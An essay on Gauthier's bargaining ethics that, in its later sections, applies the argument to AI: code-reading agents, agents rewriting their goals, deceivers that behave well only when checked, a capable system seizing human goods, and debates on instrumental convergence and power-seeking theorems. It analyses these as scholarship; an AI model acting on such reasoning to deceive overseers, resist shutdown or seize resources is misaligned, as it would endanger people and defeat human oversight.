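Suppose Ada can spend the day picking 1 basket of apples for herself in her own orchard or helping in Ben's, which brings him 2 baskets. Ben can pick 1 basket for himself or help Ada, which brings her 3. Ada's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Ben helps | Ben stays home |
|---|---|---|
| Ada helps | 3, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Ada stays home | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Staying home is the dominant strategy for both, so without a deal they get 1 each. If they could make a deal, they might agree that both will always help. But they could also agree that one of them will help on only some days, and Gauthier's theory is meant to be a way of choosing between such deals.

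Ada and Ben each start from the best deal the other could accept without ending up worse off than with no deal. In Ada's, Ben helps every day and she helps every second day. She would average 3.5 baskets a day, 2.5 more than with no deal, and he would average 1. In Ben's, Ada helps every day and he helps one day in three. He would average 8/3 baskets a day, a gain of 5/3, and she would average 1.

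Ada and Ben can't both get their greatest possible gain. Gauthier measures each person's concession as the share of that gain she gives up. His rule, minimax relative concession, tells the bargainers to make the largest concession as small as possible. Under it, Ada helps every day and Ben helps on eight days out of nine. Ada averages 8/3 baskets (about 2.67) and Ben averages 19/9 (about 2.11), so each gives up a third of their greatest possible gain. If Ben also helped on the ninth day, Ada would get 3 baskets and Ben 2, but Ben would be conceding 40 per cent and Ada only 20 per cent.

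Many economists prefer a rival to Gauthier's rule, John Nash's bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two gains. The product is 2 × 1 = 2 if both always help and about 1.85 under Gauthier's deal, so Ben gets no day off under Nash's rule. Ada and Ben's desire for apples doesn't determine which rule they should use, and if each insists on the more favourable one, they may end up with no deal.

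Uzan-Milofsky (2006), in *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory*, observes that Gauthier's bargainers never bluff, lie or threaten. She argues that he has built impartiality into his idea of a rational bargainer, and so assumes the moral standards he is supposed to derive. This seems right to me as a criticism of the bargaining stage, since a skilled negotiator who cared only about getting apples would bluff whenever that would get more of them.

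The outcome also depends on what happens if the talks fail. Suppose Ben has been stealing Ada's harvest. If theft were the starting point, Ada would have to give him something to stop. Gauthier rules this out with what he calls the Lockean proviso, which roughly forbids bargainers to include in their starting positions anything they gained by making others worse off. His reason, as Uzan-Milofsky explains it, is that an agreement with an unfair starting point would be unstable. Ada would certainly want to escape such an agreement, but that alone gives Ben no motive to stop stealing before the talks begin.

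### Two kinds of maximiser

Once Ada and Ben have made their deal, each would still do better by staying home. This is the problem that Hobbes's Foole raised.

Gauthier compares two kinds of agent. A straightforward maximiser always picks the act with the highest expected payoff, given what others do, so he breaks a bargain when he expects to gain more by breaking it. A constrained maximiser keeps fair, beneficial bargains with others she expects to keep them, even when she would gain more by breaking them. If she expects her partner to cheat, she cheats too.

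Unlike the patient reciprocators of the repeated game, two constrained maximisers who trust each other will not raid each other even in a season they know to be their last. A constrained maximiser also keeps her word after her partner has done his part and can't take it back, so she isn't relying on her choice as evidence of what he will do.

If everyone's character were plainly visible, constrained maximisers would do better than straightforward maximisers. In the prisoner's dilemma, constrained maximisers would score 3 with each other and 1 with everyone else, while straightforward maximisers would score 1 with everyone. Parfit noticed that an early version of Gauthier's argument depended on this unrealistic assumption. According to Uzan-Milofsky, Gauthier responded by assuming only that people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions fairly well but not with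 certainty.

### How well agents must read each other

Let p be the probability that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate. Let q be the probability that a constrained maximiser mistakes a straightforward maximiser for a constrained one and is exploited. In all other cases both players defect. Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population.

A constrained maximiser meets her own kind with probability r and then averages 3p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 2p. Otherwise she meets a straightforward maximiser and averages 0q + 1(1 − q), or 1 − q. Her overall average is

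1 + 2rp − (1 − r)q.

A straightforward maximiser gets 5 when he fools a constrained maximiser and 1 the rest of the time, so he averages

1 + 4rq.

Constraint therefore pays if 2rp is greater than 4rq + (1 − r)q. Dividing by 2rq gives

p/q > 2 + (1 − r)/(2r).

| Share of constrained maximisers (r) | p/q must exceed |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.06 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.2 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 6.5 |
| 0.01 | 51.5 |

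For any prisoner's dilemma, let T be the payoff for exploiting someone, R the payoff for mutual cooperation, P the payoff for mutual defection and S the payoff for being exploited. The condition is then

p/q > (T − P)/(R − P) + (1 − r)(P − S)/(r(R − P)).

The first term compares what a cheat gains by fooling someone with what honest partners gain by cooperating. The second reflects the danger of being exploited, which grows as honest partners become rarer. Uzan-Milofsky reports that Gauthier measures translucency by the ratio p/q, and that he too concludes that this ratio can be lower when there are more constrained maximisers.

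Suppose p is 0.8 and q is 0.2, so p/q is 4. If half the population is constrained, constrained maximisers average 1.7 and straightforward maximisers average 1.4. If only a tenth is constrained, the averages are 0.98 and 1.08, so the straightforward maximisers do better. The two groups do equally well when one fifth of the population is constrained.

Gauthier claims that a population of constrained maximisers would be rationally stable. In this example it would be, but so would a population of straightforward maximisers, because a lone constrained maximiser would find nobody to cooperate with and would occasionally get fooled. The argument therefore gives an agent a reason to stay trustworthy among trustworthy agents, but not to become trustworthy when nobody else is.

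Two constrained maximisers can also misjudge each other, so that one cooperates while the other defects. Franssen's *Constrained maximization reconsidered* (1994) improves Gauthier's model by allowing for this accidental exploitation. Such accidents needn't weaken the case for constraint if the payoffs are 5 for exploiting, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited. An accident then gives the pair 5 points in total, compared with 2 if both defect, and over time a constrained maximiser will exploit as often as it is exploited.

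A more serious objection, from Franssen, is that the argument may apply only to a single rational agent entering a population that follows fixed rules. The calculation treats r as given while one agent chooses a disposition. If everyone else is also choosing one, r depends on what they expect one another to choose, which the calculation doesn't determine.

### Better cheats and lighthouses

Constrained maximisation also has alternatives other than straightforward maximisation. Gauthier's constrained maximiser cooperates with anyone she expects to cooperate, including people who would cooperate whatever she did. A more selective agent could cooperate with constrained maximisers and exploit the unconditional cooperators, getting 5 from each of them instead of 3. Constrained maximisers would still gain by dealing with her, because she would treat them fairly. The selective agent therefore does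 better than the constrained one wherever there are unconditional cooperators.

Another difficulty is that recognising a cheat helps only if others can exclude him, and Uzan-Milofsky points out that Gauthier says little about how they would do this. It is hard to keep a tax evader off the roads, or to stop a ship from steering by a lighthouse its owner didn't help pay for. In the street lighting example, suppose eight of the ten people are constrained maximisers and buy a unit each. Each of the eight nets $3, which is better than a dark street, but the two who bought nothing get $8 each, even if everyone on the street knows they are cheats.

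### Parfit's hitchhiker

Gauthier claims that an agent can sometimes profit by becoming trustworthy, which we can grant. He also claims that it is then rational for her to do what a trustworthy agent does.

Parfit imagined a man whose car breaks down in the desert at night. The only other driver around will take him home for a large reward on arrival. The man can't lie convincingly, so if he would see no reason to pay once home, the driver will realise this and leave him in the desert. He is better off as someone who would pay. But once he is home, he already has what he wanted from the driver, and paying will only cost him money.

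According to MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?*, Gauthier argues that it is rational to acquire the disposition to behave morally towards others who share it, because this brings the highest utility one can get in practice. He also argues that once an agent has the disposition, it is rational to act on it, so the man should pay.

Parfit accepted that it can be rational to acquire such a disposition, but he denied that acting on it must also be rational. In one of his examples, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that threats no longer influence him and the robber has nothing to gain by carrying them out. It is rational for him to take the drug, even though it leads him to act irrationally, such as by telling the robber that he loves his children and asking him to kill them. Parfit called cases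 like this rational irrationality.

Another example makes the same point without a drug that causes general confusion. An eccentric offers a woman $10 million to press a button that will make her disposed, for the rest of the day, to pull out some of her hair whenever she hears a certain word. She presses it and collects the money, and later someone says the word. Pressing the button was an excellent decision, but pulling out her hair now seems pointless.

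The driver helped because he correctly foresaw that the man would pay, whereas the eccentric paid the woman for pressing the button, whatever she did afterwards. Gauthier could therefore restrict his principle to dispositions that benefit the agent because others foresee that the agent will act on them.

This restriction still permits carrying out threats. Suppose a grower is disposed to blow up both orchards, with himself and his neighbour in them, unless the neighbour hands over his harvest. Neighbours who can read his character will usually give in, but if one refuses, the restricted principle requires the grower to set off the bomb. To avoid this, one could add that carrying out the commitment must leave the agent better off than if he had never made it. The man from the desert meets this condition, since he is poorer but home, but the grower does not, since the bomb would kill him.

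Together, the two conditions give plausible results in all these cases, but a straightforward maximiser would still ask why he should accept either condition when he could keep the money.

Gauthier replies that a fully rational agent can reflect on her standard of deliberation and "change that standard in the light of reflection". An agent who uses ordinary maximising to choose between dispositions should choose constraint, so by her own standard she should stop deciding case by case.

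The driver needs to know only whether the man will pay, not whether paying is rational. But the dispute over whether it is rational matters if the man is clever enough to reconsider once he is home. The driver will also foresee whether he would then talk himself out of paying, so a disposition is valuable only if it survives the agent's own reflection.

Gauthier doesn't say much about how an agent could acquire such a disposition. This is Chiotis's main objection to constrained maximisation in *Morals by Convention* (2012). Uzan-Milofsky also doubts that calculation alone could change people in this way. She reports that in 1993 Gauthier stopped defending the details of *Morals by Agreement*. He later moved away from utility maximisation towards "resolute" deliberation, in which an agent sticks to a plan she had good reason to adopt.

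### A bargain nobody made

The man in the desert made an actual promise to the driver. Gauthier's theory requires agents to keep such promises and also to follow the terms they would have agreed to in an ideal negotiation that never took place.

If the woman had turned down the eccentric's $10 million offer, she would have been foolish, but the fact that she should have accepted clearly gives her no reason to pull out her hair. For almost any act, someone could imagine an offer that would make it rational to promise to do it. Gauthier therefore has to explain why his imaginary negotiation should bind anyone when so many other imaginary deals do not.

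In 2013, Gauthier answered that following the terms of this negotiation brings society as close as possible to a voluntary association. That might appeal to people who already value voluntary association, but it gives an agent that wants only apples no reason to follow the terms, even though the theory was supposed to work for such an agent.

A more modest version of the idea is easier to defend. Agents who could recognise each other and go straight to a reasonable deal would avoid the time and risk of haggling. This would give them a practical reason to adopt a standard of fairness. But they would all have to adopt the same one, and Gauthier's standard and Nash's already give different results in the case of Ben's day off.

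### Kindness for the wrong reason

Suppose a grower finds a stranger asleep under her trees and beats him for fun. On Gauthier's theory, she makes a mistake because people disposed to do such things miss out on valuable agreements. The stranger's pain matters only indirectly, because it explains why he would have insisted on terms that forbid the beating. Many philosophers object that this is the wrong kind of reason, and that the beating is wrong because of what it does to him.

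The theory also gives the wrong kind of protection to things that cannot suffer. If a trading program with no feelings offered excellent deals on the condition that nobody walk across a certain field, the grower would have the same kind of reason to stay off the field as she has not to beat the stranger.

Gauthier has a partial defence. His theory allows people to care about the stranger for his own sake, and those who do have a better reason to leave him alone. Gauthier wants to give a reason to those who don't. Anyone who thinks all reasons come from an agent's own goals has to connect that reason to the agent's goals, so it is bound to sound self-interested. Their alternative may be to admit that the uncaring grower has no reason to leave the stranger alone.

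The theory also fits how people often experience morality, as a burden they accept because they want others to accept it too. Gauthier thought that people who gain from working together would come to care about one another, as members of an orchestra might. That is plausible for humans, but the argument gives no reason to expect the same feelings in an agent with a very different psychology.

This defence makes the motive more respectable but no more reliable. A constrained maximiser who cares about nobody will look for the least demanding disposition that still gets her into agreements. She also has a reason to weaken other people's ability to judge her, if she can do so without losing their cooperation.

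### Agents that can read each other's code

People have to guess one another's dispositions from faces, gossip and past behaviour, but computer programs could in principle read each other's code. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before it moves.

Two players can each submit a program to play a prisoner's dilemma for them. One such program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, they get 3 each. If one player switches to a program with a different text, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching, so they cooperate even though they play only once. Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium.

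Between copies of this program, p is 1 and q is 0, so constraint benefits them however rare they are. But the program defects against an equally trustworthy program whose text differs by a single space. Later researchers designed more flexible programs, including some that cooperate if they can prove that the other program will cooperate. No method can predict the behaviour of every possible program, so an agent that wants others to trust it may have to keep its code simple enough for them to analyse.

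Reading an agent's code also helps only if the agent will run that code. If a cheat can show one program and run another, q becomes large again.

Readable programs don't guarantee fair terms either. A counterpart of the folk theorem applies to them, so unfair terms can also be an equilibrium. A program could be written to cooperate only with partners that accept a raid every second season, as Ben accepted Ada's, and to defect against any program that refuses. If it is the only program of this kind, accepting the raids may be the partner's best reply.

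### Agents that rewrite their own goals

An agent that can change its own code may also be able to change what it wants. Bostrom argues that agents usually have a strong reason not to do this. For example, an agent that wants apples would end up with fewer of them if it made itself want pears instead. But he describes an exception for an agent that is missing out on good deals because others don't trust it. Such an agent might adopt keeping its commitments as a final goal and let others verify the change.

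Making promise-keeping a final goal would remove the problem at the front door, where a man who wanted only to keep his money would have to act against his goals to pay the driver. An agent with the new goal will pay because it wants to keep its promise, so both the change and the payment are rational by the ordinary instrumental standard. The change would also answer Chiotis's question about how an agent acquires the disposition, at least for agents that can edit themselves.

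*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) examines when an artificial general intelligence would change its own utility function. The change must serve its current goals, it must care how other agents treat it, and those agents must be able to observe its goals at least in part. An agent far more powerful than everyone around it would have no such motive to change.

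They present these cases as a challenge to a strong form of the orthogonality thesis, on which almost any combination of intelligence and final goal is possible in any environment. A smarter agent may see an advantage in changing its goals, which a less intelligent one would miss. They accept the weaker claim that almost every combination is possible in at least one environment. That is enough to show that intelligence alone doesn't determine an agent's goals.

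The changes they describe are also not always improvements. An agent dividing $100 with a partner might make itself hate any share below $80, so that the partner has to accept $20 or get nothing. If both do this, neither gets anything. An agent could likewise become a more effective blackmailer by making itself want to carry out its threats.

Even a reputation for complete honesty can be a disadvantage. Suppose an agent is defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker who knows the castle is strong will leave, one who knows it is weak will destroy it, and one who is unsure will only raid the fields. An agent that everybody knows cannot lie will say the castle is strong whenever this is true, so the attacker can infer from its silence that the castle is weak. If the agent loses 100 when the castle is destroyed and 10 when the fields are raided, the honest agent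 loses 50 on average, while one that everybody knows might lie loses only 10.

Miller and colleagues also point out that the power to change one's goals makes reputation less effective at deterring cheating. An agent that has just cheated a partner could visibly rewrite itself to be honest and win new partners, so it has less to lose by cheating. But once everybody knows that an agent could make itself honest, its failure to do so will look suspicious.

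An agent that becomes trustworthy by changing its goals may not stay trustworthy. Before the change, it could hide a mechanism that will later restore its old goals. Its partners would have to search for the mechanism, and so would the changed agent, since it no longer wants the old goals back.

Further changes to an agent's goals can also turn it against what it originally wanted. In one of their examples, an agent that wants paperclips and an agent that wants thumbtacks form an alliance, and each comes to value both equally. They then meet a powerful third agent that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its goals. They agree because they expect to gain more in thumbtacks than they lose in paperclips, so the first agent ends up hating paperclips. It could have prevented this by refusing any later change that would not serve its original goal, but its partner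 would then have had less reason to trust it.

### Detection and deception

Gauthier expects people to get better at reading one another. On Uzan-Milofsky's account, this raises p while q stays constant, so constrained maximisers do increasingly well. But straightforward maximisers have good reason to become more convincing. If half the population is constrained and p is 0.8, constraint is the better choice only while q is below 0.32. If straightforward maximisers became convincing enough to raise q from 0.2 to 0.4, straightforward maximisation would be the better choice.

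The payoffs also determine who gains more from improving, straightforward maximisers at deception or constrained maximisers at detecting it. Raising q by 0.1 increases a straightforward maximiser's average payoff by 0.4r, while lowering q by 0.1 increases a constrained maximiser's by 0.1(1 − r). These gains are 0.2 and 0.05 when half the population is constrained, and 0.36 and 0.01 when nine tenths are. As a population becomes more trustworthy, its members therefore gain more from getting better at deception and less from getting better at detecting it.

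Deception also has disadvantages for the agent. Miller and colleagues note that an agent's actions tend to reveal its goals, and that disguising those goals means sometimes acting against its own interests. An agent spread across many places would find the disguise even harder to keep up. Honest agents can also help their inspectors by making themselves easier to understand, while a deceptive agent has to hide something. These factors make deception easier to detect, but a deceptive agent can act against its interests less often by behaving well only when it thinks someone is checking.

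As with raids that may go unnoticed, making all agents more capable doesn't clearly favour either deceivers or those they try to deceive. But an agent that can fool everyone except its equals has a reason to be trustworthy with its equals and only to seem trustworthy to everyone else. Even perfect judgement of character would not protect those whose cooperation brings no benefit, since Gauthier's bargain excludes them.

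## What happens when an agent no longer needs others

Other people can punish an agent that cheats by retaliating, damaging its reputation or excluding it from future bargains. Honesty serves the agent's goals only if others can do this, or if they have something it wants and can't simply take. Arguments from mutual advantage, which try to ground morality in what each party gains by cooperating, therefore depend on the parties being roughly equal in power. One may be stronger, but each must be able to make the other worse off by refusing to cooperate.

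### Equality as a premise

Hobbes openly assumes that people are roughly equal in power. In the thirteenth chapter of *Leviathan*, he grants that some are stronger or cleverer than others, but thinks the differences are too small to make anyone safe, because "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest" by plotting in secret or joining with others. Two chapters later, he adds that even if people are unequal, they should treat each other as equals, since those who think themselves equal will not make peace on any other terms. This gives the stronger party a reason to treat others as equals only if their refusal to make peace would leave the stronger party worse off. Hobbes accepts this implication when he discusses God's right to rule, writing that if any man had possessed irresistible power, there would have been no reason for him not to use it to rule everyone else as he saw fit.

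Hume reaches a similar conclusion in the *Enquiry* that describes the sensible knave. He imagines rational creatures living among us who are so weak that they could never "make us feel the effects of their resentment". He thinks the laws of humanity would bind us to treat them gently. But because they could not resist us, we would owe them no justice, and they could own nothing except what we chose to leave them.

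Humanity, in Hume's sense, is a feeling for others that most people have but an agent that wants only apples lacks. People who have the feeling can also ignore it. Hume writes that Europeans were tempted by their superiority over Indians to see themselves in this position, and that they threw off the restraints of humanity along with those of justice.

Gauthier's theory has the same limit. He says that animals, the unborn and people with severe congenital disabilities fall "beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". He doesn't object to others loving and protecting them, but his theory gives someone who doesn't love them, and has nothing to gain from them, no reason to spare them.

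Critics object that what a morality of this kind requires depends on who has power. Suppose Ben owns the only cider press in the valley and is a good judge of character. Ada then has reason to deal fairly with him. If she builds a better press or learns to deceive him, that reason disappears, although Ben can suffer as much as before. Other social contract theories avoid this result by changing the conditions of the bargain. John Rawls, for example, asked what people would agree to behind a veil of ignorance that hides whether they are strong or weak. But a strong agent that wants only apples may have no reason to keep terms it would have accepted only if it hadn't known it was strong.

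### The Lockean proviso and the pure maximiser

Gauthier's Lockean proviso gives the weak some protection by barring bargainers from counting what they gained by making others worse off. It measures gains and losses against how each person would have fared in the other's absence, and it allows a person to make someone else worse off if she must do so to avoid ending up worse off herself.

The proviso gives odd results in some cases. Suppose Ada and Ben land on an island whose trees yield 10 baskets a year, and Ada, who is faster, picks them all. She would have had the same 10 without Ben, so she hasn't profited from his presence, and the proviso seems to allow this even though he goes hungry. If she then beats him until he grows her 5 more baskets, she has more than she would have had without him, which breaks the proviso. But suppose the island would have yielded 20 baskets if Ada had been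 alone. Forcing Ben to work now brings her from 10 to 15, still less than 20, so the proviso may permit the beatings. It is hard to believe that whether she may beat him depends on how much the trees would have yielded without him.

A more basic question is why an agent that cares only about its own goals should respect the proviso at all. Gauthier argues that threats are not credible because a rational agent would not carry out a threat if doing so left it worse off. But an agent that can bind itself to keep promises can presumably also bind itself to carry out threats, like the grower with the bomb.

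His better argument is that both sides suffer when someone carries out a threat, so both would gain if neither could make one. This is persuasive when the two sides are equals. It fails when one side can easily threaten terrible harm and has little to fear in return, because that side would lose by giving up threats.

Ben could commit himself to refusing any deal that violates the proviso, but Ada could just as well commit herself to refusing any deal that respects it, so being able to commit gives Ben no advantage over her. Even if he commits himself first, Ada will go on using force if it already gets her more than his terms would.

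Gauthier acknowledges that parties with superior technology will often be able to impose an unfair arrangement, and he advises someone in Ben's position to acquiesce in one if it is the best he can get. He says that his argument for the proviso depends on an equality that differences in technology remove. He therefore concedes most of what is at issue, because the question is whether a much more capable agent would have reason to treat others fairly.

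### Illustration: bargaining over 100 baskets

Suppose two parties can produce 100 baskets together, and each wants only baskets. This invented example shows how power affects the terms of a deal even when nobody uses force. Under Nash's rule, the deal again maximises the product of the two parties' gains over their disagreement payoffs, which are what they get without a deal.

If neither party would get anything without a deal, and the stronger party's share is x baskets, the product of the two parties' gains is x(100 − x), which is greatest when x is 50. If the stronger party could get 80 without a deal and the weaker party nothing, the product is (x − 80)(100 − x), which is greatest when x is 90. The deal adds 20 baskets to what they would have had, and they split those equally.

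| Disagreement payoffs (stronger, weaker) | Shares under the deal |
|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 50, 50 |
| 80, 0 | 90, 10 |
| −10, −90 | 90, 10 |

In the last row, the stronger party has threatened to start a fight that would cost it 10 and the weaker party 90. It gets 90 baskets, the same as if it could produce 80 alone, because its share is always 50 plus half the difference between the disagreement payoffs. An agent can therefore increase its share either by raising its own disagreement payoff or by lowering the other party's, which is why critics say that bargaining without the proviso rewards threats.

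The proviso would rule out the last row. It would also rule out the second if the stronger party could get its 80 baskets only by robbing the weaker party. If the stronger party can grow them on its own land, the proviso lets it count them as its starting point in the bargain, and Gauthier's rule of minimax relative concession also gives 90 and 10. A party that could produce 98 alone would get 99 under the deal and leave the other with 1. Respecting the proviso therefore doesn't stop the weaker party's share from shrinking towards nothing as the stronger party becomes more self-sufficient.

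### Illustration: trade or seizure

So far the stronger party has still wanted a deal. Suppose now that it can either trade with the weaker party or try to seize the weaker party's goods. Trading for as long as they both live would be worth 50 in total to the stronger party, while the goods are worth 100. These numbers are again invented. If the stronger party tries to seize the goods and fails, it gets nothing and the trade ends.

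| | Chance of success | Cost of the attempt | Expected value of seizing | Value of trading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60% | 40 | 0.6 × 100 − 40 = 20 | 50 |
| After | 99% | 5 | 0.99 × 100 − 5 = 94 | 50 |

The stronger party trades in the first row and seizes the goods in the second. Its goals and the values of the goods and the trade are the same in both rows. The only change is that it has become better at taking what it wants. When an attempt at seizure costs 40, seizing is better than trading only if the chance of success is above 90 per cent. When an attempt costs 5, the chance only has to be above 55 per cent.

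The weaker party can defend itself by making seizure less profitable. If it could burn 60 of the 100 before losing them, seizure would be worth only 0.99 × 40 − 5 = 34.6, and the stronger party would go back to trading. The threat is fairly credible, because the weaker party would lose the goods anyway. But a more capable opponent would also be better at seizing the goods before they could be burned.

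### Comparative advantage

Some economists would reply that the strong always have something to gain from trading with the weak. Suppose Ada can pick 10 baskets of apples or bake 10 loaves in a day, while Ben can pick 1 basket or bake 3 loaves. Ada is better at both. But to bake 3 loaves, she would have to give up 3 baskets, while Ben would give up only 1. If Ben bakes 3 loaves and trades them to her for 1.5 baskets, she has 1.5 baskets more than if she had baked the loaves herself, and he has half a basket more than he could have picked. Ben has a comparative advantage in baking, which means he gives up less than Ada does for each loaf.

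The arithmetic is correct, and it holds however much better Ada becomes, as long as she and Ben still give up different amounts to bake the same bread. But it compares trading with not trading, so it assumes that Ben keeps his oven, his land and his freedom. If Ada could pick 2 more baskets a day on the land where his bakery stands, she would gain more by evicting him than by buying his bread, even though he would still have a comparative advantage in baking.

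Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee that Ben can live on what he earns. If he needs 2 baskets a day to survive and earns only 1.5, he will die unless he owns something else. When engines replaced horses in most work, horses still had a comparative advantage in some tasks, but many horses' work was no longer worth the cost of their feed.

Peter Salib, a legal scholar, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, accept that trade needs secure property, and in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) they propose to have the law provide it. They think humans and advanced AI systems could end up in a prisoner's dilemma, where people defect by shutting down or retraining a system and the system defects by attacking people. Salib and Goldstein suggest giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for certain harms. A system with these rights could make many small, profitable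 deals with people, and would lose all future deals if it attacked them.

In the seizure example, the proposal raises the value of trading. If that value rose from 50 to 80, an attempt at seizure that cost 5 would need more than an 85 per cent chance of success to be better than trading. That could prevent many conflicts. But a system capable enough to succeed 99 per cent of the time would still attack, because seizure would be worth 94. Property rights might even help a system become that capable, since it could spend its earnings on becoming stronger.

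AI systems might want to protect property law, as a defender could answer, because they would need it for trade among themselves. But laws protect weaker groups only if somebody can enforce them against stronger ones. People have often respected property within their own group while taking it from outsiders, as Hume's Europeans did.

In *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, Mossakowski and Grass (2026) also look for something that people could offer a superior AI system. They warn that such a system would lack a robust reason to keep cooperating if people ignored its goals, and that people could no longer enforce an equilibrium once it had surpassed them. They suggest that human creativity and unpredictability might interest it enough that it would want to cooperate. This could work only if the system valued those traits, and even then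 it might be content to keep a few interesting people. Mossakowski and Grass find a more robust basis for cooperation in agents that follow moral norms of their own, even to their own disadvantage. Such agents would behave better because they had different goals, rather than a better way of pursuing the same ones.

### Instrumental convergence

The seizure example assumes that the stronger party wants what the weaker party has. Bostrom argues that this would be true of agents with very different final goals. According to his instrumental convergence thesis, certain things would help an agent achieve almost any final goal in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom lists five: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, thinking better, having better technology and acquiring resources.

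Even a modest goal could lead an agent to acquire a lot of resources. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check repeatedly that there are 32. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but the agent will continue as long as checking doesn't require giving up anything it cares about. Similarly, an agent that cared only about one small region of space might gather resources from everywhere else to defend that region.

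Bostrom cautions that knowing what an agent will find useful doesn't tell us which plan it will choose, and that better technology may not be worth the resources needed to develop it. If an agent's rivals are about as powerful as it is, they may already have taken everything within its reach. He also says that we don't yet understand how uncertainty about other powerful agents would affect what an agent does. His examples are therefore most convincing for an agent that has, or could soon get, a decisive power advantage.

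Bostrom draws on the thesis to warn about good conduct that rests on instrumental reasons. His example is an agent that wants only to calculate digits of pi. He grants that people might be able to arrange things so that acting morally is the best way for it to get more digits. But if it came to expect more digits from destroying humanity than from continuing to cooperate, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn". The stronger party in the seizure example changes in the same way. Its partner could have traded with it happily for years and still learned very little about what it would do once seizure became easy.

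### Random desires

Several philosophers doubt that the thesis supports such predictions. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his goals, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he would rather spend the time on other things. People sometimes reply that pursuing wealth and power would have much smaller drawbacks for a superintelligent agent. Gallow answers that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes that the drawbacks are small has already assumed something about the agent's desires.

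Gallow tests the thesis on an imaginary superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are random. Each complete way the world might go gets a number that measures how well it satisfies her. The numbers are independent of one another and have the same average, and each is as likely to fall a given distance above that average as below it. He then asks what Sia would do if she always maximised expected utility.

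The agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two options. But three biases appear when she has several options or makes a series of choices, though some of these results also assume that the numbers follow the same bell curve.

Sia tends to choose options that leave less to chance. An option that could lead to many different worlds usually mixes good ones with bad ones, so its expected utility tends to be close to average. An option whose outcome is certain is more often the best available, and also more often the worst.

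She also favours options that leave her more choices later. Suppose she will see five prizes, one a day, and the game ends when she takes one. The first prize has a one in five chance of being her favourite, so if she can count on choosing well later, there is a four in five chance that she waits.

Finally, she tends to preserve her desires. Suppose she can choose between prizes A and B if she keeps her desires, but will get A if she changes them. There are three possible results: keeping her desires and getting A, keeping them and getting B, or changing them and getting A. Each is equally likely to be the one she likes best, so she keeps her desires two-thirds of the time.

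Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, technology or resources. Even the preference for having more choices can lead an agent to risk its life. In his example, the agent, Sia, can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. If she plays and survives, she gets the same choice again. Because roulette can lead to more choices, she is more likely to play it. He concludes that the biases he does find at best weakly support Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default outcome of creating a superintelligence.

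This result depends on what it means for desires to be random. Here it means that knowing how much Sia likes a world in which she has 1,000 baskets doesn't help us predict how much she would like one in which she has 1,001. Land and tools are useful to an agent that simply wants more of something in a way they are not to Sia. Gallow accepts that we would have to investigate which desires AI systems will actually have. His argument is a good reason not to predict disaster from rationality alone.

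Gallow's results also count against the hope that rationality alone will make agents behave well. If Sia can only rob a neighbour or leave him alone, she is equally likely to prefer either. If she has three options and one is monstrous, the results imply that she will choose it at least a quarter of the time.

### How far an agent would go

Even an agent that wants money or power may want other things more. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, says that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. He distinguishes three claims that are easy to confuse: that power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals, that a wide range of agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would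 permanently lose control of its future. The argument for catastrophe depends on the third claim, which is much stronger than the others.

People often defend the claim that highly capable AI systems would disempower humans by pointing out how hard it is to give a system exactly the right goals. Thorstad replies that small errors in a system's goals wouldn't be enough to make it do this. A system that valued people's drinking green tea slightly too much would have the wrong goals, but it wouldn't enslave anybody. To do that, it would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or care so much about something else that this outweighed its concern for people.

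An agent can care about others and still attack them if its concern is too weak. Suppose the stronger party in the seizure example counted any attack on the weaker party as a loss of 40. At a 99 per cent chance of success, seizure would be worth 94 − 40 = 54. Trade is worth only 50, so the stronger party would still attack. If it counted an attack as a loss of 50, seizure would be worth 44 and it would not attack.

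Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares proved a more general version of this point in 2015. They modelled a universe divided into regions, in which an agent can take resources from one region and use them in another. If the state of a region can matter to the agent only up to some limit, and the agent can gain more than that by using the region's resources elsewhere, leaving the region alone is not its best plan. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that the theorem gives no reason to expect the limit to be low for the region where people live. He argues that designers could make the agent care about that region more than any other, and it would move resources there. He is right about the theorem, but designers would still have to succeed in making the agent care about that region.

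Thorstad also criticises a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021. They showed that if an agent's rewards are rearranged among the states it could reach, options leading to more states tend to be best under most of the rearrangements. Since shutdown is usually a single state that leads to no others, most rearrangements favour avoiding it. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same reasoning implies that most agents would go there. If a sensible agent would see that the states in Dreamland are all much the same, then the number of states an option leads to is not a good guide to what the agent would do.

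He makes a similar point about someone who can help an old lady, rob her, insult her or murder her. Most ways of rearranging the moral values of these four acts would put another act above helping, but nobody would conclude that a reasonably decent person is likely to hurt her.

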